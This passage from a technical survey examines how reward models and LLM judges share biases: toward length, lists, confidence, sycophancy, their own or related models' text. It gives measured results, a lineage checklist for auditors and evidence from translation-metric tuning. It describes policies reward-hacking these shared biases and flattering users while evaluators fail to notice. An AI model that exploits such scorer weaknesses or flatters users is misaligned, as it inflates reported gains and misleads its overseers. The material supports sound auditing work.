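Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor confident answers by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer in most settings. On mathematics questions, one recent model chose the hedged version of a wrong answer 0.7% of the time.

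To test for answer-position bias, the researchers moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions and recorded each reward model's accuracy at each position. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and the question set. Running a judge's comparisons in both orders doesn't address this bias, because it swaps the two complete answers but leaves the options in the prompt in the same order.

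**Model-specific style.** Reward models may favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than it typically was under nine others, and correlated this difference with the reward. The average correlation was weak, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. A developer who checks only for length and lists would miss such a preference, because it doesn't correspond to any single visible property of the text.

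**Agreement with a wrong user.** In this test, the researchers kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models were no more sycophantic than people, but they varied the agreeable tone of answers to questions of opinion, whereas this test checks whether a scorer will endorse a false statement. A developer should test for both kinds of sycophancy.

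**Invented detail.** Lamparth and colleagues list hallucinated supporting details among known reward-model biases. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) tested a related preference with incomplete requests, such as a request to summarize a text that the user forgot to include. The good answer asks for the text, and the bad one summarizes a text that doesn't exist. GPT-4o chose the good answer in 50% of 26 trials, and four off-the-shelf reward models did so in 54% to 85%. These rates are very uncertain because the 26 trials come from only 13 cases, each run in both orders.

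**Whitespace and typography.** Lamparth and colleagues also list redundant whitespace. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such features by counting characters: line breaks for paragraphs, exclamation marks, and the double asterisks that produce bold text. Whitespace is the easiest feature to test because it doesn't require a rewriting model. A script can insert blank lines without changing the words, so any change in the score is an error.

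### One strong judge and one strong reward model

The tests so far used different prompts for different scorers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, put 11 judges and 7 reward models through the same benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. It starts from pairs in which human annotators had preferred one answer. For most biases, a language model then adds a feature to the worse answer and weakens it in the better one, and a second model checks that the better answer is still better. The benchmark's *bias sensitivity rate* is

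$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{number of pairs judged correctly before the change}}$$

Zhou and colleagues try to separate bias from *judgment error* by counting only pairs that the scorer first got right. A judgment error is a mistake the scorer makes because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer. For example, a judge that can't do arithmetic will accept a wrong square root however the answer looks.

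The table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge with the lowest overall rate, to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two reward models that tied for the lowest. It covers the nine biases that apply to both.

| Bias | Change to the pair | Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | worse answer gets attractive formatting | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| Race | better answer mentions its author's race | 12.7% | 21.1% |
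| Length | worse answer gets longer | 11.2% | 15.5% |
| Gender | better answer mentions its author's gender | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| Sycophancy | worse answer agrees with or flatters the user | 8.1% | 13.7% |
| Confidence | worse answer sounds certain | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| Sentiment | worse answer gets an emotional tone | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Authority | worse answer cites sources | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Concreteness | worse answer gets numbers and technical terms | 1.7% | 7.9% |

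The same five biases have the highest rates in both columns, and the rank correlation between the columns is 0.88. Shared bias would produce this pattern, but part of it may arise because some changes are stronger than others. Reformatting alters a whole answer, while a citation adds one line, so any two scorers might react more to the reformatting.

Part of each rate also reflects instability. Over the nine biases, the changes turned 288 of the reward model's correct choices into wrong ones and 243 wrong choices into correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The shift toward wrong choices was much more one-sided for weaker scorers. For Auto-J-13B, a judge fine-tuned for evaluation, 1,149 correct choices became wrong and 201 wrong choices became correct over all 12 biases, and its rate for length was 73.8%.

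Accuracy on unmodified pairs does not reveal these differences. Two reward models each scored about 83%, but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the three judges that picked the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, yet sycophancy reversed only 8.1% of its correct choices in JudgeBiasBench. The design of the pairs probably explains most of the difference. Bharadwaj's two versions had nearly the same content, so judges had little besides tone to go by, whereas the sycophantic answer in JudgeBiasBench was also the worse one. A bias like this will therefore distort comparisons between models of similar quality more often than comparisons in which one model is plainly better.

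### What the benchmarks cover

Three other collections include different biases from JudgeBiasBench and can test different scorers. Park and colleagues published the EvalBiasBench benchmark alongside *OffsetBias*, a set of training data. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the CALM framework. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for biases nobody has listed.

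| Collection | Biases | Test cases | Scorers tested | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalBiasBench (Park and colleagues) | 6 | 80, made or edited by hand | judges and reward models | accuracy |
| CALM (Ye and colleagues) | 12 | 150 to 500 per bias, mostly with automatic changes | 6 judges | share of verdicts that stay the same |
| BiasScope (Lai and colleagues) | 14 to 48 found per model | automatic changes to an existing benchmark | 7 judges in the search | rise in error rate |
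| JudgeBiasBench (Zhou and colleagues) | 12 in 4 groups | 291 to 500 per bias, automatic changes | 11 judges and 7 reward models | bias sensitivity rate |

EvalBiasBench covers some failures that the larger benchmarks leave out. Besides invented content, it tests whether a scorer prefers an answer that continues the user's text when the user asked for something else, or one that obeys an instruction embedded in that text. But it has few cases, and Zhou and colleagues argue that one of its six types, a preference for familiar knowledge, is judgment error rather than bias. Park and colleagues found that length began to dominate verdicts once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one. They kept their other cases below that ratio, and Zhou and colleagues adopted the same limit.

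CALM covers the widest range of influences from outside the answer, such as a statement that 90% of people prefer one side or a label naming the model that wrote it. These matter for judges but can't be shared with a reward model that receives only a prompt and an answer. One weakness of CALM is that its measure counts any changed verdict as a sign of bias, even a change from wrong to right. CALM also repeats each comparison unchanged to measure how often the judge's verdict changes anyway. A test of shared bias should include such a control.

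BiasScope looks for biases that are not already on a checklist. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to make them more appealing, the judge under test explains its mistakes, and the teacher proposes new biases from these explanations. Proposed biases that raise the judge's error rate on a separate benchmark are added to a library of biases, and the cycle repeats. BiasScope found, for example, preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. On average, the biases it found raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points.

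Lai and colleagues count any bias that raises the error rate, however slightly, so some of the 48 they found in the weakest judge may be due to chance. Length is also hard to rule out as a cause of the errors. In a check on two judges, the rewritten answers raised error rates by about 21 points, but by only 2.2 points after they were truncated to the original length. Truncation may also have removed some of the biased content, so the 2.2-point figure probably understates the effect of the other biases.

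One result bears directly on shared bias. Lai and colleagues built a harder benchmark from ten biases that they had discovered in a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters, keeping cases that a second open model got wrong in both orders. GPT-4o then erred on 74.7% of them, and four of the five strong judges did no better than chance or worse. Selection made the cases hard, so the rates say little about everyday evaluation. But cases that misled one developer's models also misled models from other developers, which would be unlikely if each model's errors were its own. (The fifth judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, had an error rate of 20.4%, so the overlap was not universal.)

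Of the four, JudgeBiasBench is the best starting point because it applies the same changes to both reward models and judges. But like the other three, it measures only one scorer at a time.

### Measuring how far the errors overlap

Suppose a developer tests a reward model and a judge on the same 100 pairs and counts a choice as an error if it goes against the human majority. The reward model errs on 40 pairs and the judge on 41. These rates are invented but close to the average miscalibration that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for reward models. The developer can't tell from the rates alone whether the judge could catch the reward model's mistakes, so they count the pairs on which both err and find 32.

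| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model right** | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| **Reward model wrong** | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| **Total** | 59 | 41 | 100 |

If the errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be $100 \times 0.40 \times 0.41 = 16.4$. The observed number is almost twice that. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because independent errors with these totals would have a standard deviation of about 2.4. The judge errs on 80% of the pairs that the reward model gets wrong but on only 15% of the others. The correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.65. This judge would catch 8 of the reward model's 40 mistakes.

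A high overlap can have causes other than shared bias. Some pairs may be too difficult for both scorers, and on others the human majority may be wrong, so two correct scorers appear to make the same error. Checking which version the scorers chose helps to separate these causes. If both chose the longer version in 28 of the 32 shared errors, they probably share a preference for length, but if they chose it in 16, difficult pairs or noisy votes are more likely.

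The developer should also calculate the overlap separately for each feature. Suppose 50 pairs test jargon and 50 test structure, and each scorer errs on 70% of the jargon pairs and 10% of the structure pairs. Even if the errors are independent within each feature, the expected overlap is $50 \times 0.49 + 50 \times 0.01 = 25$ pairs, while pooling all the pairs would give an expected overlap of only 16. The excess is evidence that the scorers share a weakness for jargon, but it doesn't show that they fail on the same jargon pairs.

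A low overlap also does not prove that the two scorers share no bias. Suppose people prefer the shorter version in all 100 pairs, while the reward model and the judge each choose the longer version in 60, independently of each other. They share 36 errors, the number expected by chance. Both still favour length on average, so training would make answers longer and the judge would tend to reward them for it. Overlap shows how many of one scorer's mistakes the other also makes, but the skew rates are needed to show whether both are biased in the same direction.

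These results describe only the audit set. A trained policy may write answers unlike any in it, and the reward model and the judge may share more or fewer errors on those answers.

### Are these biases or legitimate preferences?

Readers often find lists useful, and a scorer is right to reward a useful list. The structure results support this objection. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often. Miscalibration was only about 15% by one published figure and 12.6% by another. A developer who looked only at skew would have removed a preference that users share.

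Much of the agreement could be due to chance. When two scorers each pick the list about 90% of the time, they will disagree on only 19% of pairs even if their choices are unrelated. The miscalibration of 12.6% to 15% is only slightly lower. The reward models had learned that people usually like lists, but the test provides little evidence that they had learned when a list is unhelpful.

The same evidence counters the objection for length and jargon. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the jargon-filled version in 20.9%, and the reward models' rates were about 26 points higher in both cases. One could still object that these long answers were artificially padded and that people like naturally long answers better. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids rewriting by using a test set of 1,000 real pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the human voter chose the shorter answer, although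 the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Such pairs are evidently common enough to collect in large numbers. But because the shorter answer won every pair, a scorer that always chose it would get a perfect result, so the set can detect a scorer that gives too much credit for length but not one that gives too little.

Whether a preference is a bias also depends on what it outweighs. When two answers have the same content, choosing the better-formatted one is reasonable. The formatting test in JudgeBiasBench gives the attractive formatting to the worse answer, and the same preference then led even the strongest judge to reverse 22.1% of its correct choices. A single scorer can behave both ways, so a developer needs both kinds of pair to measure how much weight it gives to formatting.

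A human baseline shows whether a scorer departs from the votes of a particular group of people on particular pairs, but not whether those people were right. This matters most for sycophancy, because Lamparth and colleagues point to evidence that annotators systematically reward it and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. A reward model that matched these votes perfectly would have zero miscalibration and still train a policy to flatter. If the judge matched them too, human votes from the same kind of annotator could not expose the problem. Where a question has a known answer, Fein and colleagues' test for agreement with wrong users is a better standard because it doesn't depend on annotators' preferences. Matters of taste have no such standard, so the developer has to decide whose preferences count.

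Each vote also compares only two answers, while training applies the same pressure to every answer. People who prefer a list to a paragraph in one comparison may not want lists every time. A reward model that matches their votes on each pair can still push a policy to use lists in every reply, and a judge that compares answers one prompt at a time would score each new list as an improvement.

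## Finding where the shared biases come from

If a reward model and a judge both overrate long answers, the developer will usually want another judge. Which judge would help depends on why the two scorers share the bias. Both may have learned from the same preference data, one may be derived from the other, or both may have started from similar pretraining text. A scorer's *lineage* is the data, base model, teacher and developer it comes from. Some of this is public, and the developer can test for part of the rest.

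### Common preference data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of their reward models' biases in Skywork, the public preference data used to train all four models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, they counted the cases where only one answer had a given feature. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The rate for jargon was 54.4%.

Optimization can greatly amplify such mild preferences. Suppose a reward model's only input were whether an answer contained a list. The Bradley-Terry loss would give lists a bonus of $\log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$ points. If the starting model writes lists half the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes them 99.8% of the time. The same calculation for jargon gives a bonus of 0.18 points and a share of 85%. A real reward model also takes the rest of the answer as input, so its bonus for a list may be smaller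 or larger.

It is harder to show that the reward models did learn their biases this way. The correlations in the previous section (+0.36 with the reward models' choices, −0.12 with human votes) come from the audit pairs, not the training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the features with the labels in the training sample. Those labels favoured jargon more than the audit votes did, so the reward models may well have learned to tolerate jargon from the data. Length and vagueness, the two clearest candidates for shared bias, had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the audit votes, so the sample doesn't obviously explain why the reward models favour long or vague answers more than people do.

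Only some of the labels are human preferences, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call them that. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), human raters labelled the HelpSteer2 component, which supplies 7,221 of roughly 80,000 pairs, and four other components are fully synthetic. Part of the 65.5% may therefore reflect a language model's preference for lists, and a judge related to that model could have the same preference without training on Skywork.

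There is some direct evidence that evaluation is distorted when the evaluator and the reward model learn from the same data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained policies against reward models and scored the results with two evaluators. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference pairs, and the other was a prompted PaLM 2 that had not seen those pairs. Under reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 exposed more reward hacking, with the win rates it gave the policies falling as they drifted further from their starting point. *Helping or Herding?* concludes that an evaluator trained on the same pairs as the reward model can overestimate a policy. The two evaluators also had different base models, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

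An auditor can repeat the count from the Skywork sample on any open preference data. If the data are the source of a shared bias, the features with the largest skew in the labels should also be the ones on which the reward model and the judge share the most errors. But a balanced count does not rule out the data as the source. In the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used for a helpful assistant, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Policies trained on this data still ended up writing lists about half the time.

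### Descent from one model

Developers often use a strong language model, the *teacher*, to write example answers or label preference pairs for a weaker one, the *student*. If the teacher or a related model later judges the student, it may reward habits that the student copied from the teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and distinguished three relations between teacher and judge: they can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (through fine-tuning or by learning from its outputs), or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

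In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each teacher's answers. They chose base models because an instruction-tuned model might already have been trained on another model's answers. The three teachers then judged the resulting student models in pairs on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

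Let $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The *preference leakage score* compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of what both judges give it:

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac12\left[\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i) - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j) - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right], \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i) + \mathrm{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

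Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 62% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges, but 38% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's excess is 12/50, or 24%. If there are no ties, Gemini's excess for its own student is the same, and the score is 24%. That is close to what Li and colleagues found for this pair of teachers with Mistral 7B as the student. They then varied the relation between teacher and judge:

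| Relation | Who wrote the student's training answers | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | the judge | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | a model trained on the judge's answers | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | a model trained on the judge's answers | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | a sibling, e.g. GPT-4o when GPT-4-turbo judges | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
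| Same family, other series | a newer relative, e.g. GPT-4o when GPT-3.5-turbo judges | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The inheritance rows are the most troubling for an auditor, because nearly all the effect remained after the extra step even though the judge never wrote anything the student saw. The drop within families is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker judges, and noisier verdicts would lower the score too. All five rows come from one student model and one pair of teachers.

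For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero with both student models (−0.1% and 1.7%). This could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that both judges share the same preferences and so favour both students equally, which cancels out of the formula. The score measures only how much two judges differ, so a low value does not show that either one is suitable as an independent check.

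Most of these students learned by imitation, whereas a reward model passes on only a preference between answers. The experiment closest to that case used DPO. The researchers first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, then had each teacher pick one answer from each pair and trained the student on those choices. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. Students apparently pick up much less of a teacher's preferences from its labels than from its prose, at least at the strength of optimization they used.

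Some of what students inherit is surface style. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another language model rewrite the answers before judging. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewrite removed style and to 9.8% when it removed formatting. Leakage was also lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. An auditor can run the same check by having an unrelated model paraphrase both answers in a comparison and measuring how much of the win rate remains. A large drop is evidence that the judge was responding to style, though careless paraphrasing can also cause a drop by damaging a good answer.

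The problem may have affected public leaderboards. One of the models Li and colleagues count as GPT-4's students is Vicuna, whose answer about bond purchases GPT-4 praised in Zheng and colleagues' opening example. Three versions of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. This is very weak evidence, because it covers only three models and the difference is little more than one place.

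### A judge's preference for its own text

*Self-preference* is a language model's tendency to favour its own answers when it acts as the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists preference leakage separately. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for self-preference, keeping the judge's own answers out of the comparison, doesn't stop the judge from favouring a student's answers.

The mechanisms seem to differ too. Earlier research had linked self-preference to a judge's ability to recognize its own writing. The judges tested by Li and colleagues favoured text from their students but identified it with only 30% to 53% accuracy, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained for the purpose told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left a detectable trace in their students' text.

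A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates the preference after controlling for quality. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too high. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, eight judges ranked eight answers. Judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than other judges did. One of the two was the judge's own, so the figure mixes family preference with self-preference.

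*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference. The analysis took each judge's relative score for an answer, subtracted the human score to remove real differences in quality, and then subtracted the average effect among judges from other families. The remaining effect for the three families was less than 0.04 standard deviations, well within chance. The last subtraction isolates family preference, but it also removes any preference that all the judges share, so the test could not detect a style that every judge overrated.

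### Similar pretraining without direct descent

Language models from different developers are trained on much of the same web text, and they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, though that baseline is somewhat too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to people.

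In a regression, having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to this agreement. Agreement rose by more than 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, regardless of who built them. A team that replaces a judge with an equally strong one from another company may therefore gain less independence than expected. On a second leaderboard, with 349 open models, having the same developer added nearly 7 points and having the same architecture added nearly 8.

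Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connected such similarity to judging. Their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.) A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. In the invented audit of the previous section, the reward model and the judge were both right on 51 pairs and both wrong on 32, so $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.83$. With accuracies of 60% and 59%, $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.52$ and $\kappa = 0.65$. An auditor needs only the two scorers' choices and the correct answers to calculate it.

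Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from a range of models as right or wrong, without a reference solution. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its family as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Some of this is judgment error rather than bias in the sense of the previous section. A judge that has learned a false claim will accept it from another model, however the answer is written. If the reward model has learned the claim too, the measured gain is still inflated.

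Gehrmann's test on summaries from the SEAHORSE dataset is closer to what judges usually do. Two judges from different developers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed on 89% of cases, while human raters agreed on 73%. Greater accuracy does not explain the difference, because all the language models he tested matched the human labels on only 70% to 74% of cases. If two judges were each right 72% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on 60% of cases and both be wrong on 8%. Agreement of 89% implies that both were wrong on about 22%, so roughly four-fifths of each judge's errors were on cases the other also got wrong. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

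Other tasks show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the nine members of a panel were all wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item.

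Some of a base model's biases survive the preference training that turns it into a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama, by the same developer with the same preference data, preferred "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how much their word rankings differed.

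To see whether more data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both bases under identical conditions. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With other data, about 100,000 pairs were enough to reduce it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. The same leaning was already present in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. A reward model and a judge with the same base may therefore share leanings even if their preference data have nothing in common. Christian and colleagues did not test judges, however, and the one-word answers about values that they studied are very different from ordinary chat.

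Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of the pretraining run by pretraining five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each copy saw. They then built five reward models on each copy. When one reward model was used to pick the best answer from a set, reward models from the same pretraining run scored that answer much higher than reward models from other runs did. Benchmark accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs.

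Separate pretraining runs did not make the reward models independent, however. One of the policies that learned to write lists half the time was trained against the average of five reward models, each from a different run. In the summarization task, training against the same kind of average doubled the length of the summaries. The reward models in each average had all learned from the same preference pairs and from samples of the same web text, and the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the shared biases.

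### A lineage checklist

An auditor can fill in the following entries for both the reward model and the judge, then look for matches. The last column gives the size of a related effect. The figures come from different experiments and use different units, so they cannot be added or ranked.

| Entry | What to record | Related effect |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | who chose between the answers: people, or which language model | leakage score of 5.2% when the judge had labelled the pairs |
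| Answers | which models wrote the answers in the training data | leakage score of 23.6% when the judge had written them |
| Base model | which pretrained model the scorer started from | about 27% of the variance in how reward models' word rankings differ |
| Teacher | whose outputs the scorer or policy learned from, at any remove | leakage score of 19% to 22% through one intermediate model |
| Developer | who trained it | 2 to 7 points more agreement on wrong answers |

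The teacher model is the easiest source of shared bias to miss. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that the common recipes for training a specialized judge have it learn from explanations written by a larger model. Such a judge may share its teacher's preferences even if it has a different name and developer. The age of the models that wrote the answers also matters. On mathematics problems, judges trained on answers from older models lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points of accuracy on answers from newer ones. A reward model and a judge that both learned from old answers may therefore both misjudge a new policy's answers.

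One example pairs a reward model from Bharadwaj and colleagues, built on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The two have different base models and developers. The reward model's labels come partly from people and partly from language models, some of which may be related to GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's preference data or teacher models. The pair is therefore known to differ on two of the five entries and may match on the other three.

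An undisclosed entry should count as a possible match. Even full disclosure could not prove independence, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors among judges. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. A checklist would have listed different developers and left the other entries blank, so the auditor would have found the problem only by comparing the models' errors. If nobody can make that comparison for a reward model and a judge, the judge's score should not count as independent confirmation of the gain.

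## Evidence from machine translation

Machine translation provides an unusually clear test of shared bias. Developers tune translation systems with automatic metrics and then score the results with related metrics, much as chat developers use reward models and judges. But translation researchers also regularly pay trained people to grade the same output. If several metrics show a large gain but the graders find none, the metrics probably share an error.

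### Metrics that select and metrics that score

Translation metrics fall into a few families. *Lexical metrics* measure the overlap between a translation and a human reference translation. BLEU counts matching word sequences, and chrF counts matching character sequences. *Neural metrics*, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are language models fine-tuned to predict human quality ratings, so they are built much like reward models. Most of them also take a reference as input, but *quality estimation* metrics, such as CometKiwi, need only the source text and the translation. The newest family is language-model judges.

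A common way to tune a system's output with a metric is *minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR). The system samples many candidate translations of a sentence, and the metric scores each candidate as if the others were references. The system then outputs the candidate with the highest average score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} M(x, y, y')$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $C$ is the set of candidates, and $M(x, y, y')$ is the metric's score for $y$ with $y'$ as the reference. Suppose the candidates are "The meeting is on Tuesday", "The meeting takes place on Tuesday" and "They cancelled the meeting". The first two score high against each other and the third scores low against both, so MBR picks one of the first two.

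MBR closely resembles best-of-n, with the metric serving as the reward model. The usual baseline is *greedy decoding*, which outputs the most probable next word at each step and uses no metric. The gain is the increase in an evaluator's score from greedy decoding to MBR.

MBR selects translations that the metric overrates, so its output exposes the metric's weaknesses. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used it this way and found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Training COMET on additional synthetic examples did not fully remove the weakness. A second metric with the same weakness would also overrate a translation with the wrong date.

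### A gain that human graders did not see

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran an early large test of whether a second metric can detect the first one's mistakes. They sampled 128 candidate translations per sentence, used many different metrics to choose among them, and scored each metric's choices with the other metrics too. Human annotators also marked errors in the translations for six language pairs.

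In one row of their results, using MetricX to choose translations improved its own score from 1.58 with greedy decoding to 0.656 (MetricX estimates errors, so lower is better). XCOMET-XXL, a large neural metric not used in the selection, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5. However, chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3, and COMET-22 and BLEURT fell slightly.

A developer who tuned with MetricX and kept XCOMET-XXL as an independent check would have seen estimated errors drop by 58% and XCOMET-XXL scores improve too. But the human graders found translations chosen by a single metric no better than greedy ones. Google developed MetricX and the translation company Unbabel developed XCOMET, but both metrics learned from similar human ratings. A lineage checklist should catch this kind of match.

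Compared with human ratings, neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations that other neural metrics had chosen, as well as those they had chosen themselves.

Human graders preferred translations chosen by an ensemble of metrics to greedy ones. This is probably because a candidate that benefits from an error unique to one metric gains little from the others, so it is seldom chosen. Errors that all the metrics share would remain, as they did when Eisenstein and colleagues averaged several reward models and still got policies that overused lists.

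### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave the general problem a name and a definition. Normally a metric's score for a translation is $\mathcal{M}(x, h(x), r)$, where $h(x)$ is the system's translation of source $x$ and $r$ is the reference. *Metric interference* occurs when the translation itself depends on a metric:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}\big(x,\; h(x; \mathcal{M}'),\; r\big)$$

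The metric $\mathcal{M}'$ that influenced the system can be the same as the evaluator $\mathcal{M}$, or correlated with it for reasons other than quality. Interference is *direct* if the metric chooses among outputs at test time, as in MBR. It is *indirect* if the metric affects the model's weights, by selecting training data or supplying preferences for tuning. Training a chat model against a reward model and then scoring it with a related judge is indirect interference.

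To measure direct interference, Pombal and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter translation model, Tower-v2, produce 20 candidates per sentence. These are the results from English into Chinese:

| Evaluator | Greedy | COMET chooses | BLEURT chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| XCOMET-XL | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
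| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

Each metric's scores were highest for the translations selected with that metric. Scores on the other neural metrics mostly rose by less, and scores on the lexical metrics fell. Selecting with COMET slightly lowered BLEURT scores, and vice versa, but in the other three language directions, selecting with either metric raised scores on both.

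COMET rose by 1.16 points. In an earlier calibration cited by Pombal and colleagues, people preferred the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time when COMET scores differed by that much. That calibration used systems that had not been tuned on COMET, so it probably overstates the difference here.

Correlations between metrics were a poor guide to which ones would also show the gain. Across ordinary translations of the same sentences, COMET correlated at 0.67 with chrF but only 0.56 with CometKiwi. A developer who used low correlation as a sign of independence would therefore have picked CometKiwi, which showed the gain, over chrF, which did not. Two metrics can correlate because both track quality or because they share errors, and only shared errors inflate a gain.

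**Language-model judges.** The same thing happened when two language models fine-tuned as judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, chose translations from Chinese into English.

| Who chooses | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (greedy) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

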